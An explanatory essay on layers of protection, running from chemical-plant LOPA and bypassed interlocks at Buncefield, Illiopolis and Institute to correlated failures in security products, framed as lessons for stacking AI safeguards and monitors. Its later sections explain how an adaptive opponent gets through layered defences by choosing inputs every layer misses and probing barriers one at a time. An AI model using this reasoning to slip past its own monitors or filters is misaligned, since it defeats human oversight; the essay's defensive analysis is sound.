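# Layers of Protection Against a Hazard That Adapts: From Process Safety to AI Safeguards

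## How layers of protection work in a chemical plant

Process safety is the branch of engineering that tries to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at sites that make or store dangerous materials. Because any one safeguard will sometimes fail, engineers put several between a hazard and the people it could hurt. Each safeguard is called a layer of protection, or a barrier, and can be a device, a system or a human action that should stop a chain of events before it causes harm. If the layers fail independently of one another, engineers can multiply their failure probabilities, so a few mediocre safeguards together give a very small chance of disaster. Developers of AI models also stack safeguards, for instance by training a model to refuse dangerous requests and by filtering its inputs and outputs, and they may be tempted to multiply failure probabilities in the same way. Chemical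 engineers have had about thirty years to learn when that calculation is valid.

The standard example is a storage tank that can overflow. Petrol arrives by pipeline or ship, a gauge measures the level, and an operator stops the transfer when the tank is nearly full. If the gauge sticks, petrol keeps arriving, spills over the top and collects in the bund, the walled enclosure around the tank. Its vapour drifts outwards until a spark ignites it. A tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed in this way on 11 December 2005. The vapour ignited about 26 minutes after the overflow began, according to Chambers and Pearson (2011), *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*. The fire engulfed 20 large tanks and burned for five days. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reports 43 minor injuries and a cost of around £1 billion, and notes that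 many people could have died if it had happened on an ordinary working day instead of early on a Sunday morning.

Safety engineers often picture such a sequence using the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error. He compared an organisation's defences to a row of cheese slices. Each slice has holes, such as a worn sensor, an operator covering two jobs, or a skipped test. The holes open, close and move as equipment ages and shifts change. A fault that gets through one slice is usually stopped by the next, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. The model explains how a plant can run for years without an accident despite defects in every layer, but it is not quantitative.

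A bow-tie diagram has one loss event at its centre, such as petrol escaping from the tank. Causes are on the left, consequences are on the right, and barriers sit on the lines that connect them to the event. Barriers on the left keep a cause from leading to an escape, and those on the right limit the harm if petrol does escape. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) also marks on its version how each barrier decays and which controls limit that decay.

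Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) follows one path at a time through the bow-tie, from one cause to one consequence, and assigns a number to every step. Several chemical companies developed versions of it in the 1990s. They compared their methods at a 1997 conference of the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of AIChE. Bridges and Dowell, two of the method's originators, were the principal authors of a textbook published in 2001. They think engineers have since carried out several million of these analyses.

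### From scenario to target

An analyst begins with a scenario, usually from an earlier study in which a team systematically searched the plant for things that could go wrong. For the tank, the scenario might be that the gauge sticks during a delivery, petrol overflows, and a large vapour cloud forms and explodes.

The sticking gauge is the initiating event, the fault or action that starts the scenario, and the analyst gives it a frequency per year. Every later number in the calculation is a probability, a number between zero and one with no units. Bridges and colleagues still meet analysts who mistakenly multiply two frequencies, which gives an answer in accidents per year squared. Under IEC 61511, the international standard on safety systems in the process industries, analysts may not claim that ordinary control equipment has fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09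 a year. They commonly round this to 0.1, or once in ten years.

The analyst next lists every safeguard that could interrupt the scenario, and most of the skill lies in removing those that don't qualify. A safeguard earns credit only if it is an independent protection layer (IPL), meaning that it does not depend on the initiating event or on any other layer counted for the same scenario. *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, from the consultancy Primatech, gives three minimum tests: the layer must be effective, so that it prevents the harm when it works as designed; independent, in this sense; and auditable, so that someone can check periodically that it works and is as reliable as the analyst claims.

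Some safeguards that look like layers fail these tests. An alarm by itself is not a layer, because it cannot stop the flow of petrol. Chambers and Pearson explain that the layer has to include the level detector, the alarm, the operator who responds and the valve or pump that ends the transfer, and that its failure probability has to cover all of them. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), British guidance written by the Process Safety Leadership Group after Buncefield, gives no safety credit for fire-fighting systems in this scenario, since they cannot keep an overflow from exploding or shield people from the blast. It also gives no credit for operators who happen to walk past. The tank gauge's own high-level alarm gets no credit either, because the scenario starts with that gauge stuck.

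Suppose that three layers survive. Each has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. One divided by that probability is its risk reduction factor, so a layer that fails one time in ten reduces the risk tenfold. The accident frequency is then

accident frequency = initiating frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × PFD₃

where each PFD is one layer's probability of failure on demand. With illustrative figures for the tank:

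| Step in the scenario | Figure | Frequency that remains, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks and the tank goes on filling | 0.1 a year | 0.1 |
| Separate high-level alarm; operator shuts the inlet valve by hand | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Safety instrumented system closes its own shut-off valve | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Gas detector in the bund stops the supply pump | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

A safety instrumented system uses sensors, a controller and valves, separate from the normal control system, to bring the plant to a safe state. The gas detector acts only after petrol has begun to spill, so it counts as a layer of protection only if the pump stops before the cloud reaches an ignition source. The leadership group noted that gas detection has a poor reliability record, and a real study would need evidence for the 0.1 figure.

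The last step is to compare the estimated accident frequency with the company's target for accidents of this severity. If the target is 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years, the tank just meets it and the analysis ends. If the target is once in a million years, the same tank misses it by a factor of ten and needs another layer or an improvement to an existing one.

Bridges and colleagues regard any calculated risk below 0.0001 a year as "meaningless and not supportable", which includes the tank's 0.00001. They say that each input is typically uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, and that the errors need not cancel, because the same managers and maintenance department look after all the equipment. When maintenance slips, all the failure rates rise together.

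Their evidence is a comparison with nuclear power. Licensing studies put the chance of a core meltdown at one in a million per reactor per year, but they count eight meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, which is nearer one in a thousand. Their count is rough and includes three accidents that they say were never made public, but the five published ones alone would still put the prediction off by a factor of several hundred. They suppose that predictions of around one in ten thousand for chemical plants are off by a factor of a hundred, which is a guess. The practical advice does not depend on that guess. It is to use the method to compare one design with another, and not to treat its result as a forecast.

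### When layers fail together

Multiplying the layers' individual failure probabilities is a shortcut. The exact probability that both the alarm and the gas detector fail is the probability that the alarm fails times the probability that the gas detector fails *given that the alarm has failed*. Analysts drop that condition when they believe the two failures are independent. Common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several layers at once, make that belief false.

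Suppose the operator's alarm response and the gas detector both relied on closing the same inlet valve, and the valve jammed one time in twenty when needed. Each layer might fail one time in ten overall. Multiplying those probabilities gives 0.01 for both failing together, but the true figure is a little above 0.05 because a jammed valve defeats both layers. The tank would explode about five times as often as calculated. A shared power supply, or a technician who miscalibrates two sensors on the same afternoon, can also make layers fail together.

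Analysts usually handle this with a blunt rule. When a shared cause affects two layers, Primatech advises taking credit for only one of them, and a cautious analyst picks the less reliable one. For the tank with the shared valve, the pair would then count as one layer with a 0.1 probability of failure, and the result would be 0.0001 a year, ten times the target. That overstates the risk by about a factor of two, which is acceptable because the analyst doesn't have to estimate how often the valve jams.

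Several more specific rules follow from the same idea. An analyst may not credit a control system's alarm when that system's failure started the scenario. The same work group, such as one operating shift, may not appear twice in one scenario, because distraction or bad information tends to affect the whole crew. UKOPA (2008), an association of British pipeline operators, recorded the recommendation after Buncefield that a tank's overfill protection be physically and electrically separate from its gauge. IEC 61511 allows two layers to share a component if that component is much less likely to fail than the rest of the layer, but Chambers and Pearson warn that this is difficult to demonstrate. When the layers are clearly dependent, Bridges and colleagues hold that LOPA does not apply and the analyst must use fault trees or event trees, which are slower but can represent the shared parts explicitly.

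### What users get wrong

After Buncefield, British fuel storage companies sent their LOPA studies to the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, whose laboratory reviewed a sample. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) covers 15 studies, seven of them in detail. The review relied only on the documents, so its findings concern the reasoning in the studies and don't show how dangerous the tanks were.

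The reasoning in these studies was often poor. Many did not show that their layers were independent, and the same level sensor or controller often appeared in more than one layer. One company counted the failure of its automatic gauge as an initiating event and then took credit for that gauge's alarm as a protection layer. It also claimed that staff training reduced risk fivefold, and the reviewers suggested removing that claim. Others counted a small workforce twice, first to argue that few people would be near the tank and then to argue that anyone near it would be unlikely to die.

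Splitting an event into small steps lowered its estimated frequency even further. One company considered a ship arriving with more ethanol than the receiving tank could hold. It multiplied 14 deliveries a year by a probability of 0.001 that the ship carried too much, 0.001 that an outside inspector missed it and 0.1 that the operator didn't notice during the transfer. The result was about 1.4 in a million a year, before counting any protection layer. The reviewers thought the frequencies were too low and doubted that the steps were independent.

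A second round of studies, which followed the 2009 guidance, made the same mistake more plainly. One operator read the tank gauge and another dipped the tank to confirm the reading. The company gave each an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get a combined failure probability of one in a million. Chambers and Pearson object that two people who work together at one site do not err independently, and that a second check may add little or nothing. They also report that the regulator's specialists already considered 0.001 very low for a single operator. An engineer at another company could not say where its error figures came from, only that the company had always used them.

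Despite errors in their arithmetic, 11 of the 15 studies in the first review recommended that the company install an overfill system built to the standard or upgrade to one, and the reviewers approved of this recommendation.

The originators' main complaint is that analysts pick failure probabilities from published tables and never check that the equipment achieves them. For example, a pressure relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, but maintenance staff often fit block valves on either side so that they can remove it for testing. If someone leaves a block valve shut, the relief valve can't work. Several companies found that their relief valves failed on 0.1% to 2% of demands, while the block valves were wrongly closed 1% to 4% of the time, even when tagged to stay open. The committee behind the CCPS handbook of failure data therefore set the failure probability of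 the whole arrangement at 10% until a site can prove better. Similarly, the usual reliability calculation for safety instrumented systems covers the instruments but omits the chance that someone has left the system in bypass, meaning deliberately switched off or overridden.

Bridges and colleagues also describe analysts who "cook" a disappointing result by adding extra probabilities, such as the chance that the vapour will not ignite or that nobody will be standing nearby, until the result drops below the target. Bridges and colleagues now advise leaving such factors out wherever possible. But they also think that industry tends on balance to overestimate its risks and buy safety systems it does not need, partly because companies run LOPA on every scenario, when its inventors intended it for 1 to 5 per cent of them.

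Buncefield exposed a different kind of error, in which analysts assume the wrong consequence and even flawless arithmetic doesn't help. Before 2005, they argue, most analysts would have expected spilled petrol to burn as a pool inside the bund, which is serious but far from catastrophic, so the layers that engineers now consider necessary would have looked excessive.

### What the multiplication takes for granted

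Some of these failings yield to better training and better records. Others touch conditions that the formula needs in order to mean anything.

Demands must be independent of the state of the layers. A layer's probability of failure on demand is an average over time, so it is the right number to use only if the layer is no more likely to be faulty when a demand comes than at other times. In an example from Bridges and colleagues, electric heating keeps a water pipe in Houston from freezing. If the power fails once a year and the weather is below freezing for one week in 52, the pipe should freeze about once in fifty years. But freezing weather also causes power cuts, so the pipe will freeze more often than that.

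Past failures must also be a guide to future ones. A relief valve in clean gas has a different failure record from one in acid, and either record holds only while the plant keeps up the maintenance that produced it. Safety engineers test and audit largely to keep the old data valid. Equipment degrades in ways engineers have seen before, at rates they can measure.

LOPA also assumes that the people in the system mean well. It treats human failure as error, such as an operator missing one alarm in ten because they are busy, tired or confused. But staff sometimes bypass safeguards deliberately, usually for reasons that seem sensible at the time, and in 2017 attackers got into the safety system of a plant in Saudi Arabia.

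The method does take intruders into account. CCPS lists seven core attributes of a protection layer: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. Primatech describes access security as physical and administrative controls that make unintended or unauthorised changes less likely, including protection against physical and cyber attack. A safeguard must meet this condition before an analyst may count it, but the formula has no term for it. An analyst who has confirmed that the controller cabinet is locked therefore enters the same 0.01 for the safety system, regardless of who might try to open it.

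## Why plant staff switch off their own safeguards

A locked controller cabinet keeps strangers out, but the staff who work beside a safeguard every day are best placed to disable it, and they often hold the key. They do not want an accident, and they would usually be its first victims. They disable the safeguard because it stops them from doing something they want to do and believe is safe. They fall somewhere between a stuck gauge, which behaves the same whatever safeguards surround it, and an attacker, who looks for a way through. The more trouble a safeguard causes them, the more likely they are to defeat it.

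Most bypasses use a feature that the designers provided on purpose. A technician cannot test a level sensor during a delivery if the test shuts the inlet valve, so the safety system has an override. Start-up can also require a bypass, because an interlock (a control that blocks an action until conditions are safe) may hold a valve shut only because the vessel is still cold or empty. *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management*, by Deshpande, describes the rules at Total's Port Arthur refinery in Texas, which allow maintenance bypasses for testing and repair, operational bypasses to keep running after staff have confirmed that an instrument is faulty, and "permissive" bypasses for start-up.

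An operator can switch on an override from the control room, or a technician can wire around a field device, which AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* calls jumpering. Staff can also suppress an alarm, or force a signal by entering a fixed value so that the controller reads "normal" whatever the sensor measures. Many safety controllers also have a key switch. If an engineer leaves it in the programming position, the logic can be changed, a weakness that attackers exploited in Saudi Arabia in 2017.

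Some bypasses are accidental. *You Have SIS Bypassed Right Now and Don't Know It* (2021), a conference paper about safety instrumented systems, points out that plants control official bypasses with alarm logs, authorisation and audits. Staff can still disable a component out in the plant, where the control room cannot see it, sometimes without realising it. According to AIChE, this happened at Buncefield, where poor maintenance training and outdated procedures led staff to bypass the interlock inadvertently after the site changed a safety device.

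### Illiopolis, 2004

Formosa Plastics made PVC from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable gas, at its plant in Illiopolis, Illinois. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reconstructs the explosion there on 23 April 2004 in *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007).

An operator was washing out an empty reactor, and his next step was to drain it from the floor below. The Board concluded that he probably went to the wrong reactor, which stood in the same position in another group of four. That reactor was in the middle of a batch at about 70 pounds per square inch, and an interlock held its bottom valve shut at any pressure above 10. He likely thought the valve had failed. He disconnected its air lines, attached an emergency air hose and opened the valve.

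About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride poured out. The operator had told nobody about the bypass, and the plant had no indicator for it, so his colleagues upstairs probably took the falling pressure for a malfunction. They stayed to vent the reactor, and the vapour exploded within about five minutes. Five workers died and three were severely injured.

Borden Chemical, the previous owner, added the air hose so that operators could override the interlock in an emergency. If a reaction began to run out of control, they could connect the reactor to an empty one to relieve the pressure, which would also spare the company a release that it had to report to regulators. The interlock would have prevented this because the pressure in such an emergency is always high. Borden required a supervisor's permission to use the hose.

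Borden's 1992 hazard review recommended improving on that rule with a system that needed a supervisor's key, but the company never installed one. A 1999 review accepted the interlock, procedures and training as sufficient. In February 2004, under Formosa, an operator used the hose without permission and emptied the wrong reactor into another vessel, which vented vinyl chloride to the air. Formosa retrained its operators and set a deadline of 1 April for a new bypass design. Staff met several times but could not agree on one, and the explosion came three weeks after the deadline.

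Asking permission was also inconvenient. Only the upper floor had instruments showing what a reactor was doing, and operators on the lower floor did not normally carry radios, so an operator with a stuck valve had to climb the stairs to find out why. When Formosa bought the plant in 2002, it abolished the group leaders, who knew when a bypass was acceptable and were usually close by, and left one shift supervisor to cover the whole site.

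### Institute, 2008

At Illiopolis, one man was probably mistaken about where he was standing, but at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, bypassing safeguards had become a habit, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

The plant made the insecticide methomyl and destroyed the leftovers by heating them in a vessel called the residue treater. Because methomyl gives off heat as it breaks down, operators had to partly fill the vessel with clean solvent and heat the solvent to about 135 °C before adding any waste. The methomyl would then decompose as it trickled in instead of accumulating. An interlock held the feed valve shut until the solvent was hot enough.

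The heater was too weak to bring the solvent to its target temperature. Several operators told investigators that it could reach only about 130 °C. Some of them began bypassing the interlock when the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the target, and the heat from the first methomyl warmed it the rest of the way. Each start-up without an accident seemed to confirm that the bypass was safe, but it showed only that the solvent had been nearly hot enough.

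In August 2008 the unit was restarting after a long shutdown, with a new control system that engineers had not finished checking. Managers had set no deadline, but stocks of methomyl were running low and demand was high. Early on 28 August an operator began feeding waste into the treater. The crew had not filled it with solvent or heated it, and they had bypassed the temperature interlock. Programmers had also left a bypass on the interlock that should have kept the feed valve shut until liquid was circulating.

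Equipment faults upstream had raised the methomyl in the waste to as much as 40 per cent, from a normal level of about 22 per cent. Laboratory samples had shown a problem, but the crew did not review the results. The crew also did not sample the treater, and the night shift did not tell the day shift that the feed had started. In the evening the temperature and then the pressure began to climb. Two operators went out to look, and the vessel exploded at 10.33 p.m. One died at the scene and the other 41 days later. Six firefighters and two contractors received treatment for possible chemical exposure, and officials advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors. Debris hit the shield around a nearby tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people at Bhopal in 1984, but did not damage the tank.

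Bayer's hazard analysis had considered a runaway reaction in this vessel and concluded that the interlock and the written start-up sequence were enough protection. These are two safeguards on paper, but one crew dropped both during a difficult start-up, along with the sampling that might have warned them. The common cause was the crew's workload and beliefs, which are harder to spot on an engineering drawing than a shared valve.

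A password was supposed to protect the interlock, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could override safety systems that were troublesome during start-up. The Board also found that managers were so remote from daily operations that they did not know some operators bypassed critical interlocks. As at Illiopolis, the company had recently removed a layer of supervision, with Bayer replacing its first-line supervisors with self-directed teams between 2004 and 2007.

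### Why people do it, and how often

Operators often have good reason to suspect the instrument. In the tank example, the safety instrumented system has to act only when the gauge has stuck and the alarm has also failed, which happens 0.01 times a year, or once a century. Suppose that its sensor also shuts the valve needlessly once every ten years. An operator who assumed that each trip was false would be right ten times out of eleven, and could spend a career at the tank seeing only false trips. Better upstream layers increase the share of trips that are false, because they leave fewer real demands for the last layer to act on.

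Companies seldom publish how often their plants run with a safety function bypassed, but there are estimates for factory machinery. For a 2006 study, the German accident insurers consulted about 1,000 safety experts, who estimated that workers had permanently or temporarily defeated the protective devices on at least 37 per cent of stationary industrial machines. DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, says a typical reason is to make the work simpler or faster. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports that a later German survey of 840 specialists, from 2019 to 2022, put the share at over a quarter and the resulting injuries at about 10,000 a year.

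These are experts' estimates, and the difference between the surveys may reflect different questions as much as any improvement. A guard on a lathe also has little in common with a shut-off valve on a petrol tank. Still, the worker who defeats a machine guard is often the person it protects, so danger to oneself is evidently not enough to prevent the practice. EUROGIP reports that the later survey also found a statistically significant link between managers' tolerance of tampering and accidents, though a correlation can't show which caused which.

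### What a bypass does to the calculation

A bypassed layer fails every time. If a layer normally fails on a fraction *p* of demands, and staff have it bypassed on a fraction *b* of them, then

effective failure probability = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *p*

For the tank's shut-off system *p* is 0.01, and the tank's other figures stay as they were.

| When staff bypass the shut-off system | Its failure probability | Explosions per year |
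|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 5% of the time, at random | 0.0595 | 0.00006 |
| During half of the demands | 0.505 | 0.0005 |

In the second row the accident becomes about six times as frequent, so a tank that barely met its target no longer does. In the third row it becomes about fifty times as frequent, or once in 2,000 years instead of once in 100,000.

The second and third rows could describe the same tank. A system that staff bypass for 5 per cent of the year will be out of action for half of the demands if demands are about 19 times as common during those hours as at other times. That ratio is plausible because staff bypass safeguards when something is going wrong or the plant is in an unusual state, which is when safeguards matter most. Bayer's temperature interlock was needed mainly at start-up, which was when operators bypassed it. An audit that counted only the hours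 in bypass over a year would have found very few.

Better hardware helps little if staff keep bypassing it. If the company replaced the shut-off system with one that failed only once in 1,000 demands, and staff still bypassed it 5 per cent of the time, its overall failure probability would be about 0.051. The tenfold improvement in hardware would reduce the risk by only about 14 per cent.

Other layers do not make up for a bypassed safeguard if staff bypass them on the same occasions. Suppose the crew switches off both the shut-off system and the gas detector during 5 per cent of deliveries, because both have been giving trouble. The chance that both fail rises from 0.001 to about 0.051, and explosions again become about fifty times as frequent.

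An analyst who cannot estimate *b* can treat the layer as absent. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought LOPA would probably have disqualified the Illiopolis interlock because its bypass was "easily used, poorly controlled, untraceable". The supervisor's permission would not have counted either, because the Board did not regard a procedure as an independent layer.

### Rules, locks and better heaters

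The usual remedy is a permit. After the Illiopolis explosion, Formosa's three other PVC plants required a manager's signature and a list of substitute safeguards for each bypass, and told staff to reassess every bypass after 24 hours. Deshpande's refinery allows a bypass to last 60 hours, or five shifts, and requires further authorisation to extend it. Staff post the form at the control panel and mention the bypass at each handover.

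Time limits work well against forgotten bypasses, but they don't limit how many bypasses there are. At the tank, one full 60-hour bypass a year takes up 0.7 per cent of the time and raises the accident frequency by about two-thirds. Five raise it more than fourfold. A limit also has to fit the job, because a bypass can cause damage quickly, as it did within five minutes at Illiopolis. JOIFF's *An Interlock bypass bites again*, which reprints an AIChE safety bulletin for industrial firefighters, advises staff to ask whether a bypass timer allows enough time to start the unit but not enough for an accident.

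Substitute safeguards can do more. If a shut-off system is bypassed 5 per cent of the time, its effective failure probability is 0.0595. That falls to 0.0145 if an operator watches the tank level during the bypass and misses one overfill in ten. The full benefit depends on the operator's checks being independent of the other layers. Most of the extra measures that Deshpande suggests for an overfilling petrol tank are checks by an operator, and the main remaining layer in his example is an alarm that an operator must respond to. If the same tired person does both, the plant gains much less than these figures suggest.

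A permit system also works only if people apply for permits. The operator at Illiopolis needed permission and didn't ask for it. Port Arthur's procedure requires no risk assessment form for a permissive bypass, on the grounds that the start-up procedure already demands close attention. That is sensible when crews follow the start-up procedure, but Bayer's crew had abandoned theirs.

Alarms and logs that reveal a bypass would have helped at Illiopolis. If the operators upstairs had known that someone had opened the bottom valve by hand, they would have had far more reason to run. But at Institute the control system already showed the status of its safety interlocks on a colour-coded display, and this made no difference to staff who regarded the bypass as normal. Logs also miss what staff do out in the plant. AIChE's *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again* (2025) describes a 2017 accident at a Dutch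 refinery, where operators used manual switches in the field to bypass a furnace's low-flow interlock. When the flow stopped, the burners kept firing and a tube ruptured. Nobody was hurt, but the unit was out of use for about a year.

Locks are stronger than rules because they make a safeguard less convenient to bypass. The Board thought that a site-wide policy combined with physical control of the air hoses would probably have prevented the Illiopolis explosion. Formosa's plant in Delaware City went further and chained each reactor's bottom valve with two locks. The cleaning operator held one key and a control room operator held the other. In May 2005 the control room operator handed over the second key, as the policy required, so that the control room would not be left empty. The cleaning operator then went to the wrong reactor, with nobody else there to check, undid both locks and released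 about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride.

All these measures leave the original reason for the bypass in place. A bigger heater would have removed it at Institute, and a display beside the valves showing which reactors were under pressure would have removed it at Illiopolis. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) likewise argues that workers often defeat guards on factory machines because the machines give them no safe way to set them up or clear a fault. A two-year study of computer-controlled machine tools by Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, summarised in *why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, found that poor design was a major influence and that operatives often thought the guards impractical.

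When a safety system trips falsely, engineers can install three sensors and close the valve only when two of them agree. If each sensor is wrong one time in 100, independently of the others, two will be wrong together only about three times in 10,000. This reduces both false trips and missed overfills, though faults that affect several sensors at once limit the improvement. Each trip brings its own false alarms, which is another reason to leave out the unnecessary safety systems that Bridges and colleagues think industry buys.

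To remove the reason for a bypass, a company must know about it, and it can ask its staff, which it could not do with an enemy. Operators at Institute openly told investigators what they had been doing and why, and their managers could have asked them too. To estimate *b*, a company can also count how often its safety system is in bypass when it might be needed, which for the tank means while petrol is flowing in. Waiting for real demands would take too long, since they come about once a century.

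## How an opponent gets through layers that would stop a random fault

Unlike a worker who bypasses an interlock to keep the plant running, an opponent wants to cause the harm that the layers exist to prevent, and chooses actions based on the safeguards in place. The multiplication for the tank assumes a hazard that doesn't adapt in this way. Petrol vapour drifts with the wind, regardless of where the gas detector's coverage is worst.

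Opponents can break that assumption by attacking something that several layers share, going around the layers altogether, or choosing an input that every layer handles badly. They can also break it by learning from each failed attempt or waiting until the layers are weak.

### Shared parts and ways around

When two of the tank's layers shared a valve, the extra risk depended on how often valves jam. Someone who wants the tank to explode can jam the valve deliberately, however reliable it has been. Against that person, the two layers protect the tank no better than the measures that keep people away from the valve.

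Security products on a computer have a similar weak point, because they all depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system. Dark Reading's *When Layers On Layers Of Security Equals LOL Security* describes a demonstration in which Rahul Kashyap of the security firm Bromium adapted a single piece of publicly known attack software until it got past seven layers of protection on one machine. The demonstration does not show how often real attackers manage this, but it does show that adding security products does not necessarily add separate obstacles for an attacker.

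How much a shared part matters depends on the threat. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, discuss the internet's 13 root name servers, which sit at the top of its address system and can stand in for one another. Fires and floods at different sites are close to independent, so they will practically never disable all 13. An opponent who has to guess a separate password for each server needs about 13 times the effort of guessing one. But if every server has the same software defect, an opponent who finds it can break into all 13 with little more work than breaking into one. And if corrupting one server is enough to corrupt the rest, each additional server gives the opponent another way to corrupt them all.

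Some opponents bypass the layers entirely. Johnson and Benzinger's *Layering Boundary Protections* (2000) describes an experiment for DARPA, the U.S. defence research agency, in which they built up a computer system's outer defences one layer at a time. Protection against outside attacks tended to improve as they added layers, but attackers often had other ways around them. Johnson and Benzinger considered their data only limited support for layering.

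### Inputs that every layer handles badly

Two layers can fail together even if they share no parts and nobody can bypass them. The theory comes from software engineers, who hoped to make critical programs more reliable by running several versions side by side, each written by a separate team. Keeping the teams apart did not guarantee that the versions would fail independently, so two versions that each failed once in 1,000 times could fail together more often than once in a million.

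Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why this is wrong even when the teams work in complete isolation. Their model gives every input a difficulty, θ, which is the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on that input. For any one input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ². But inputs differ in difficulty, so the chance that both programs fail on an input drawn at random is an average over all of them:

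chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the two failure rates gives only (average of θ)² and leaves out the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Because the variance is never negative, the product underestimates the chance that both layers fail unless practically every input is equally hard.

In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases to see whether the versions failed independently. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the results. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, systems that took a majority vote among three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some trios did worse than some single versions.

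The same formula applies to any two layers that check the same inputs. Suppose 99% of inputs are ordinary and each layer misses 0.1% of those, while the other 1% are hard and each layer misses half of them. Each layer then misses about 0.6% of inputs. About 0.25% of inputs, or one in 400, get past both layers, and nearly all of those are hard. Multiplying the two averages would give only 0.0036%, or one in 28,000. The true rate is higher because a miss by the first layer is strong evidence that the input is hard, so the second layer misses 42% of the inputs that the first one missed.

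An opponent who can recognise hard inputs will send only those, and 25% of them get past both layers, about 7,000 times the predicted figure. A third layer of the same kind would only halve the opponent's success rate, whereas multiplying failure rates predicts a 167-fold improvement. It would take 15 such layers to reduce the opponent's success rate to the 0.0036% that the analyst expected from two.

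The opponent can also reuse a success. Littlewood and colleagues explain that a program that fails on an input will fail on it again whenever the same conditions recur, until someone fixes the fault. The 25% therefore applies only while the opponent is searching for an input that works. After that, the same input works every time until the defenders notice.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. An input can now be hard for method A and easy for method B, so it has two difficulties:

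chance that both fail = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative when inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then misses fewer inputs than the product of their miss rates implies. Suppose the layers in the example keep their average miss rates but are each weak on a different 1% of inputs.

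| Share of inputs that get past both layers | Weak on the same inputs | Weak on different inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by multiplying averages | 0.0036% | 0.0036% |
| Random inputs | 0.25% | 0.0011% |
| Inputs that an opponent chooses | 25% | 0.05% |

The opponent's success rate is 500 times lower, even though neither layer has improved. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for choosing each layer to be strong against the threats most likely to get past the others.

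This is harder to achieve than to set out in a table. In 2001 Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real system. They also warned that a method chosen for being different may be so much worse that two versions built with the better method are more reliable than one built with each.

Littlewood and Strigini apply the formula to two intrusion detectors, which watch a network for hostile activity, with θ as the chance that a detector misses a particular attack. The averages and the covariance then depend on how common each attack is, which attackers control. A pair that did well against last year's attacks may do badly once attackers concentrate on its weak spots. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack. If a defender doesn't know how much two detectors' misses overlap within a type, the safe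 assumption is that the pair misses as many of those attacks as the better detector would alone.

### Security products that miss the same attacks

The testing company NSS Labs measured how often real security products fail together. It ran 37 of them against sets of up to 1,711 known exploits, which are programs, data or commands that take advantage of a software flaw. *Correlation Of Detection Failures* (Frei, 2013) then calculated what 606 pairs of these products would have missed. The third column below squares the average for a single product.

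| Type of product | One product misses | Two, if independent | Two, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls and intrusion prevention on the network | 5.8% | 0.34% | 0.8% |
| Protection software on individual computers | 45.4% | 20.6% | 26.0% |

A second network device stopped about six in seven of the exploits that a single device missed, so layering helped. But more than twice as many exploits got through as would have if the devices had failed independently. NSS Labs (2013) claimed in a press release that ignoring the correlation overestimates protection "by orders of magnitude". These averages do not support that, though it may be true of particular pairs. NSS Labs sold advice on which products to combine, so it benefited from the message that the choice matters.

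In Frei's data, it mattered which products were paired. The best pair of intrusion-prevention devices missed two exploits and the worst missed 61. Of all 606 pairs of security products, only 19 caught every exploit. Frei argues that most vendors have the same gaps because they rely on the same sources of threat intelligence.

An opponent can choose an exploit that gets past every layer, so the average exploit's success rate matters less. eWEEK reports that eight of the 1,711 exploits in the 2013 test got past all nine advanced firewalls. An exploit picked at random would have had about one chance in 200 of getting past them all, but an opponent who had any of the eight would have got through nine firewalls as easily as one. The test probably understates what a determined opponent could do, because it used a fixed list and nobody adjusted an exploit after a firewall had blocked it. Similar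 checks on AI systems have the same limitation. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, finds that two AI models screening the same actions are equivalent to only about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, even with no opponent adapting to them.

### Learning from each attempt

A gauge fault that the alarm catches this year is no more likely to get past it next year, but an opponent who fails can try something else, and seeing which layer stopped them helps them a great deal.

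Suppose three barriers each let through one try in 100, independently. An opponent who has to beat all three at once, and learns only whether the whole attempt worked, needs about a million tries on average (100 × 100 × 100). If the opponent can test the barriers separately, they need about 100 tries for each, or 300 in total.

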